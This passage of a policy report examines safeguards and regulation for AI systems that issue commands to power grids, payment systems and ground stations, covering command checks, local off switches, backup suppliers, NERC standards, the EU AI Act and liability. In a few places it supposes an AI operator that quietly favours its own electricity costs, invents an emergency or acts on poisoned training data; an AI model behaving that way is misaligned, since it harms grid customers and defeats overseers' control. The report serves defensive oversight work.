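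Delays suit changes to settings particularly well. A new supplier's bank account, a clearing house's margin rate or a protection threshold can often wait a day. Commands to relieve an overloaded line and payments due the same day can't. A delay is useless if nobody reviews the waiting changes, so the owner has to make a named person responsible for that.

### Automatic checks of each command

Software can also test a proposed command before releasing it. It simulates the command on a model of the grid and rejects it if, for example, a line would overload. Such a check is much faster than a person's and isn't affected by fatigue.

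*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) found that a check can stop unsafe actions but becomes less reliable when its measurements or equipment ratings are wrong. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) found that a check gives no independent assurance when it relies on the same faulty data as the AI system.

Both studies used simulated grids, so they don't measure how well a check would work in a real control room. They suggest that owners should spend money on independent measurements and accurate records as well as on the checking software. An owner who is unsure of a line's true limit can also set the check to allow less than the official figure. With a 5% margin on a 400 MW line, the check would block commands that take the line above 380 MW, including some that are safe.

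### Safeguards against the AI operator

The company that runs the AI system may misuse its access, have that access stolen, or withdraw the service. Training the model better would not help in any of these cases. The infrastructure's owner has to keep control of the connection and be able to operate without the company.

#### Holding the keys locally

A grid company can keep the credentials for its equipment on its own computers. The AI operator then sends requests to a program at the grid company, which applies the caps and other checks, adds the credentials and forwards the command. An attacker who breaks into the AI operator can still send requests, but doesn't get the credentials and can't get around the checks.

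The owner can go further and run a fixed copy of the model that needs no regular permission from the supplier, as the Pentagon and its contractors did with Claude. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to ask whether a product can work on their premises without continuous access to the supplier's cloud. Running a fixed copy requires expensive computers and staff who can maintain them, and it doesn't remove a fault or bias that was in the model on delivery.

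#### Disconnecting the AI system

The owner must be able to shut off the AI system without the supplier's help. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend contracts that give the owner control over when to disable AI features. But a contract won't help during a fault if the only switch is on the supplier's website. The dispatcher on duty should have a local switch and permission to use it without calling a manager.

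The equipment also needs instructions for what to do after a dispatcher cuts off the AI system. Suppose the system had set a group of batteries to discharge at 100 MW. If the batteries keep following that setpoint, they will run empty, and if they all stop at once, the grid loses 100 MW. A sensible default might reduce their output over ten minutes while other plants take over. Engineers have to choose such defaults beforehand for each type of equipment.

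#### A second supplier

A second supplier reduces the harm from an outage and weakens the first supplier's bargaining position. If each is unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are unavailable at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime is caused by outages of a cloud service they share, both are unavailable at once for more than nine hours a year. An owner should ask which models and data centres a second supplier uses before paying for it as a backup.

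The backup also has to run regularly. If nobody has used it since it was installed, it may lack the latest network map, and staff may have forgotten how to operate it. Using it for one week in every eight would reveal such problems, but the owner has to pay two companies and test every update from both.

A second system can also help to detect bias. In the earlier example, an AI operator that owns a data centre could choose between two equally good ways to relieve an overloaded line, one of which made its own electricity cheaper. If 2,000 such choices were like coin tosses, the operator would pick the option that favours it about 1,000 times. A count of 1,100 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 cases. Real decisions are not independent in this way, because similar hours produce similar choices, but a second supplier's system could work through the same 2,000 situations for comparison.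 The grid's owner can make this comparison only if it keeps its own record of the options each time.

#### Rehearsing without AI

An owner can switch off an AI system on purpose to find out whether it has a working replacement. By the earlier calculation, replacing the system that makes 600 changes in an evening would take ten dispatchers working by hand. If conventional automation could make 450 of those changes, three dispatchers could handle the other 150. A rehearsal would show whether the automation can make that many changes and whether three qualified people can get to the control room in time.

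Rehearsals also maintain people's skills. Mitchell and colleagues point to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less prepared people are to take over when it fails. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn of this loss of manual skill. Working without AI one evening a month would give dispatchers regular practice, though with several shifts, each person might take part only a few times a year.

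Switching the AI system off for practice evenings costs money because the grid runs less efficiently without it. If the system saves $20,000 an evening, 12 practice evenings a year cost $240,000. An owner who finds that too expensive, or thinks switching the system off is too dangerous even on a quiet evening, already depends too much on its supplier.

### Comparing the safeguards

Most safeguards deal with either sudden errors or gradual ones, and few help with both wrong commands and the loss of the AI service. Infrastructure owners therefore need several safeguards that do not all rely on the same data, software or people.

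| Safeguard | Failures it addresses | Failures it misses | Cost in speed or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing data out over a one-way link | Intrusion and commands through the AI system's data link | Bad advice that staff follow | The AI system can't act through this link |
| Human approval | Wrong or unauthorised commands that a dispatcher can recognise | Errors that also appear on the dispatcher's screen; errors hidden among many routine requests | Seconds to minutes per command, and more staff |
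| Automatic check of each command | Commands whose harm the grid model can predict | Errors in the check's own data or model | Little time per command; upkeep of records and sensors |
| Independent protection | Damage to equipment | Many blackouts; wrong protection settings | Site visits to change settings |
| Caps on size and speed | Large, sudden changes, including those by a thief | Slow errors; several sites failing together; many voltage problems | Slower response in emergencies |
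| Narrow, expiring permissions | Actions outside the task; theft of unused access | Errors within the task | Administration, and delay when a new task needs access |
| Two-person authorisation | Misuse by one insider | Errors that mislead both people | A second person's time |
| Delay before irreversible acts | Wrong payments and settings, if someone reviews them | Errors the reviewer can't see; urgent commands that can't wait | An hour to a day per change |
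| Credentials held by the owner, with a local off switch | Theft of keys from the AI operator; continued misuse after detection | Harm before anyone notices; loss of the service | Local equipment and staff able to disconnect |
| Second supplier | Outage or withdrawal; pressure from the first supplier | Faults in anything the suppliers share | A second contract, with regular use and testing |
| Conventional fallback and rehearsals | Outage or withdrawal; loss of manual skill | Wrong commands while the AI system is running | Extra staff and less efficient operation during practice |
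| Comparing past decisions | Bias in the AI operator's favour | Sudden failures | Record-keeping and analysts' time |

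## What do laws and regulators require?

The law requires some owners to have some of these safeguards. A large North American grid company must check the background of anyone who can log in to its control systems, and a European bank must have a plan for leaving an important software supplier. Most of the rules were written before language models could operate other software, so it is often unclear how they apply to an AI system.

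### Who may hold control?

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves a standard, American grid companies must follow it or risk fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation. The cybersecurity standards are called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP).

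The CIP standards for the North American power grid sort control systems into high, medium and low impact. Before giving someone electronic access to most high- or medium-impact systems, a company must verify the person's identity, check seven years of criminal history and provide training. The same rules cover suppliers' staff, so an AI operator's engineers would need these checks and training before they could log in to a large control centre.

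Tom Alrich, who has blogged about the standards since 2013, writes in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that they contain nothing for or against AI. He had seen specialists discuss changing the personnel standard so that AI agents, which have no criminal history and can't attend training, could qualify for access. He opposes the change because he thinks nobody can audit a language model or be sure they have fixed a fault in one, and the grid needs complete certainty that an agent won't invent an emergency and switch off a line. Human dispatchers don't offer complete certainty either, but they have passed an exam, and the standards have no equivalent for a model.

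Alrich also argues that an AI system that only advises an authorised person falls outside CIP, which covers systems that could affect the grid within 15 minutes. That seems doubtful for a tool that dispatchers rely on from minute to minute. FirstEnergy's alarm software couldn't open a breaker, but its failure helped cause a blackout in 2003.

The rules are much lighter for low-impact systems, which include those at most power plants smaller than 1,500 MW. If an outside company's AI system adjusted ten wind farms of 300 MW each, it would control 3,000 MW, but each site would be subject only to the lighter rules. In a roadmap for the standards, NERC (2026) found that most of the operational technology running the grid is now outside the top two categories. Many plants, and perhaps nearly all new ones, can be accessed remotely, often by companies that are not registered with NERC. NERC can penalise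 a registered plant owner for a badly secured connection, but not the unregistered company at the other end.

Two revisions tighten the low-impact rules. CIP-003-9, which Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026* lists among this year's changes, requires owners to control their suppliers' remote access. In March, FERC (2026) approved its successor, CIP-003-11, to reduce the risk of intruders getting into these systems. CIP-003-11 suggests multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a separate device, but does not require it. In May, a team began work on a rule that would, according to *CIP Roadmap*, a slide presentation by a NERC manager (Buchanan, 2026). The planned rule applies to "interactive" access, which the standards define as access by a person, so it may not cover an AI system that logs in as a machine.

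A separate NERC project on cloud computing may matter more for AI operators. NERC wrote the current standards for computers in a utility's own buildings, and a utility has trouble proving compliance if a covered control system runs in a public cloud. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100-series" of parallel, more flexible standards for cloud services and other third parties. Buchanan reports that NERC has made the project a priority and took informal comments until 21 August. The project could determine the terms on which a model in another company's data centre may help run a major control room.

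NERC's papers on AI itself create no duties. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a response to questions from the Department of Energy, concentrates on how AI could improve reliability. The roadmap lists attacks on AI tools as a risk. In its hypothetical example, someone corrupts the training data of an automatic voltage system, which then moves transformer taps back and forth until customers lose power. When NERC asked the industry to rank 34 security risks, attacks on AI tools came 18th and unregistered third-party operators 21st. The survey is weak evidence of what the industry fears, because 43 of the 88 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks.

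#### Limits by nationality and by size

Lithuania restricts control according to a company's country of origin. Since May 2025 it has barred Chinese manufacturers, and those from other countries it regards as security threats, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. Existing sites had until May 2026 to comply. Owners may keep Chinese inverters if they block the manufacturer's remote control. The rule would not restrict an American AI operator with the same access, even though attackers could steal its credentials too.

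A cybersecurity bill that the British government introduced in November 2025 would regulate "large load controllers", companies that can remotely control at least 300 megawatts of electricity demand from devices such as car chargers and heat pumps. About 43,000 home chargers of 7 kilowatts each would reach that threshold. The companies would have to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents. Later regulations would set much of the detail.

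A threshold applied to each company separately can miss a fault that several companies share. If ten companies each controlled 290 MW, none would count as a large load controller, but an error in an AI system used by all ten could move 2,900 MW at once. The bill would also let regulators designate critical suppliers, which might allow them to regulate the operator of the shared AI system.

### What must companies test and report?

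FERC calls the CIP standards results-based, and they leave each company to decide how to comply. For high-impact systems, the company must test changes to a covered computer's software before installing them, where technically feasible. This rule works well for an AI model that runs on the control centre's own machines. If the model runs elsewhere and sends requests, its developer can retrain it without changing any software on the covered computer, so the testing requirement may never apply.

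The standards are also slow to catch up with technology. In another rule published in March, FERC (2026) approved 11 standards that make it easier for grid companies to use *virtualization*, in which one physical computer runs several simulated ones. Other industries had routinely used virtualization for well over a decade.

Some American states have started by asking utilities what AI they use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file their AI policies and an inventory of all their uses of AI within 60 days. The order opens an inquiry and does not set limits on AI. The commission will compare the policies with accepted governance frameworks. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), the utilities must report twice a year, and the commission will use their answers to decide which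 rules it needs.

The commission's definition of AI covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it includes both a forecasting model and an agent that switches lines. The inventories will therefore be most useful if they show what each system's account can change.

Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's regulator in October for a similar review, citing statements by Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). They want details of each system, the level of human oversight and the outside suppliers involved, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Those questions come closer to covering write access than a list of uses would, but a petition doesn't oblige a utility to answer them.

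Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits how far the state can restrict people's use of computers, but one section covers AI systems that control critical infrastructure in whole or in part. The company that deploys such a system must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. This duty arises after deployment, so the system may be issuing commands before the company starts writing the policy.

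#### The EU's high-risk category

The European Union's AI Act binds both the company that supplies an AI system and the company that uses it. It classes a system as high-risk if it is intended as a *safety component* in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water, or in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The supplier must manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, build in automatic logging and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. For infrastructure systems, the supplier assesses its own compliance, without an outside examiner.

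How much this covers depends on the legal meaning of "safety component". The act's main definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could describe an AI system that dispatches power plants. But an explanatory passage describes safety components of infrastructure as systems, such as water pressure monitoring, that directly protect equipment or people and "are not necessary in order for the system to function". On that reading, software that warns of an overheating transformer is high-risk, while the system that sends 600 setpoint changes in an evening may not be, because the grid needs those changes to work. Lighter duties would then apply to the second system, although it has more power to do harm.

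This part of the list does not include payment systems or satellite ground stations, so an AI system that sets margin rates or allocates antenna time would generally not be subject to the high-risk duties, even under the wider reading.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). AI systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Suppliers therefore have a reason to install their products before that date, and a grid company that buys one in 2027 cannot assume it has passed the act's tests.

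#### Security and outage rules

The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity already applies, through national laws that several countries passed late. It covers larger companies in energy, banking and clearing, and many operators of ground stations. They must manage risks from their suppliers and send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. The directive has no separate category for AI developers, but it may cover those that also sell cloud or managed IT services.

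In finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) largely replaces NIS2. Since January 2025, it has required banks, clearing houses and many other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, test their systems and plan how to leave important suppliers. The larger ones must also hire testers to attack their live systems at least every three years. Such a test can show whether an intruder could steal an AI agent's credentials, but it is much less likely to reveal that the agent pays the wrong supplier when an invoice is ambiguous.

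DORA also lets European supervisors directly inspect suppliers they have designated as critical. The first list, from November 2025, included 19 companies, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it. DORA does not cover operators of payment systems, which central banks oversee separately.

Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties, with rules in force since January 2025. The rules bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it. In January 2026, a House of Commons committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers and urged it to designate AI and cloud companies.

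### Who must be able to intervene?

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them in a safe state. The company using the system must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. That person should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

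These duties fit the safeguards that infrastructure owners need, but the act doesn't set a minimum success rate for human oversight. A certified dispatcher with a stop button might still approve three of every ten dangerous proposals. The button also doesn't help when a failure takes 24 seconds, as in Spain. An owner could comply with the act and still need caps on how quickly the AI system can move equipment.

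North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standards require the people on duty in major North American grid control rooms to hold a NERC certificate, earned by passing an exam. A company therefore could not legally leave such a control room entirely to an AI system. But the standard doesn't require a certified person to approve every command, so a company could legally have one dispatcher on duty while an AI system issues commands without the dispatcher's approval.

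American ground station licences have long imposed a comparable duty by requiring a trained operator to be present at the station, or at its remote control point, whenever it transmits. The Federal Communications Commission, which grants the licences, designed this condition to stop faulty transmitters from interfering with other users. In October 2025 it proposed replacing the rulebook that contains the condition. The proposed EU Space Act would add cybersecurity duties for satellites and their ground systems, from 2030 under the original proposal. Neither regime sets rules for whose satellite an overbooked network should serve first, which is the decision an AI scheduler controls.

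In finance, regulators emphasize how quickly the service recovers. In 2012, central banks and securities regulators agreed on 24 *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, under which a payment system or clearing house should plan to restart critical computers within two hours of a disruption and finish the day's settlement even in extreme circumstances. Fedwire's four-hour outage in 2021 shows that the two-hour target is hard to meet. If an AI system had released thousands of wrong payments, recovering the money would be harder than restarting the computers in two hours, because the transfers would already be final.

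An annex to the principles sets out what authorities expect of a payment system's critical suppliers, including reliability and information security. The principles become legally binding only when national regulators impose them, usually on the payment system and not on its supplier.

### Who is liable?

Regulators generally punish the infrastructure owner, even when its supplier made the mistake. NERC penalises the registered grid company, and under DORA a bank remains fully responsible after handing work to a technology firm. The owner then has to recover its losses from the AI operator under their contract. Software contracts often cap such claims at around a year's fees. If the annual fee is $2 million and a wrong command causes $500 million of damage, the owner, its insurers and the customers who lost power bear almost the whole cost.

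Customers hurt in a blackout may have no claim against anyone. A tenant fell on a dark staircase during New York's 1977 blackout, and the state's highest court ruled in 1985 that he could not sue the utility, Con Edison, because the landlord had the contract for lighting the stairs. The judges worried about exposing a utility to claims from millions of people. An AI operator would be one step further from the customer, since its contract is with the utility, though a court could treat a software company differently.

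New EU product liability rules strengthen consumers' position by counting software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone who is injured by a defective product, or whose private property is damaged by one, can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to apply them. They don't cover a factory's lost day of production or a grid company's repair bill, so recovering the largest losses from a blackout would still depend on contracts and proof of fault.

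A few rules let regulators penalize the AI operator itself. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a supplier that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. DORA's supervisors can impose daily penalties on a designated supplier that doesn't cooperate.

### What do the rules miss?

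| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's CIP standards | Registered grid companies | In force; cloud rules in preparation |
| New York's inquiry | Electric, gas and water utilities | First inventories due in mid-November |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Companies that let AI control critical infrastructure | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of AI safety components | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
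| NIS2 | Larger companies in listed sectors | Applies through national laws |
| Lithuania's access limits | Solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kilowatts | In force |
| UK load-control rules | Companies controlling at least 300 MW | Planned |
| DORA | Financial firms and designated suppliers | In force |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | In force, but depends on designation |
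| Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures | Payment systems and clearing houses | Binding where national rules adopt them |
| EU Space Act | Satellite operators serving the EU | Proposed |

In December 2025, nine government agencies published the most specific guidance on AI in control rooms. The guidance is voluntary, so infrastructure owners can legally ignore its recommendations on one-way data links and manual fallbacks. Without new legislation, a regulator could require a utility to follow these recommendations as a condition of approving its AI spending.

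The binding rules mostly apply to infrastructure owners. This is partly sensible, because owners can refuse to issue credentials and have a reason to be careful when a regulator holds them responsible. It works less well when the supplier is much larger than the owner. A municipal utility with 40 employees can't realistically make a large AI company disclose how it trained a model, and may have to accept the standard contract or go without. The utility also can't find out that the same company holds credentials for 60 of its neighbours.

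Regulating each sector separately can also miss risks that span several sectors. If one AI operator served a country's grid, satellite ground stations and clearing house, the energy regulator, the communications regulator and the central bank would each examine only the work in its own sector. Each might find the risk tolerable, but none would be responsible for assessing the chance of all three services failing together. NIS2 lets European authorities jointly assess the risks of a critical supply chain, and Britain's proposed power to designate critical suppliers could also help. A list of every infrastructure account that one company controls would be the obvious first step, but neither measure automatically produces one.

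The White House accord of September 2026 is aimed at AI companies across all sectors. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor with enough freedom could check things that few infrastructure owners could find out by themselves, such as how a company stores its customers' credentials and whether one employee can change the instructions of an AI system that runs a grid.

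But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its reported terms contain no limits on write access, no duty to tell infrastructure owners about model updates and no notice period before a supplier withdraws a service. Amazon, whose agents prepare Duke Energy's grid studies, has not signed it, and neither have Siemens Energy and OATI, which make AI tools for control rooms. An infrastructure owner could still make part of the accord binding by requiring the auditor's report in its contract before it issues any credentials.
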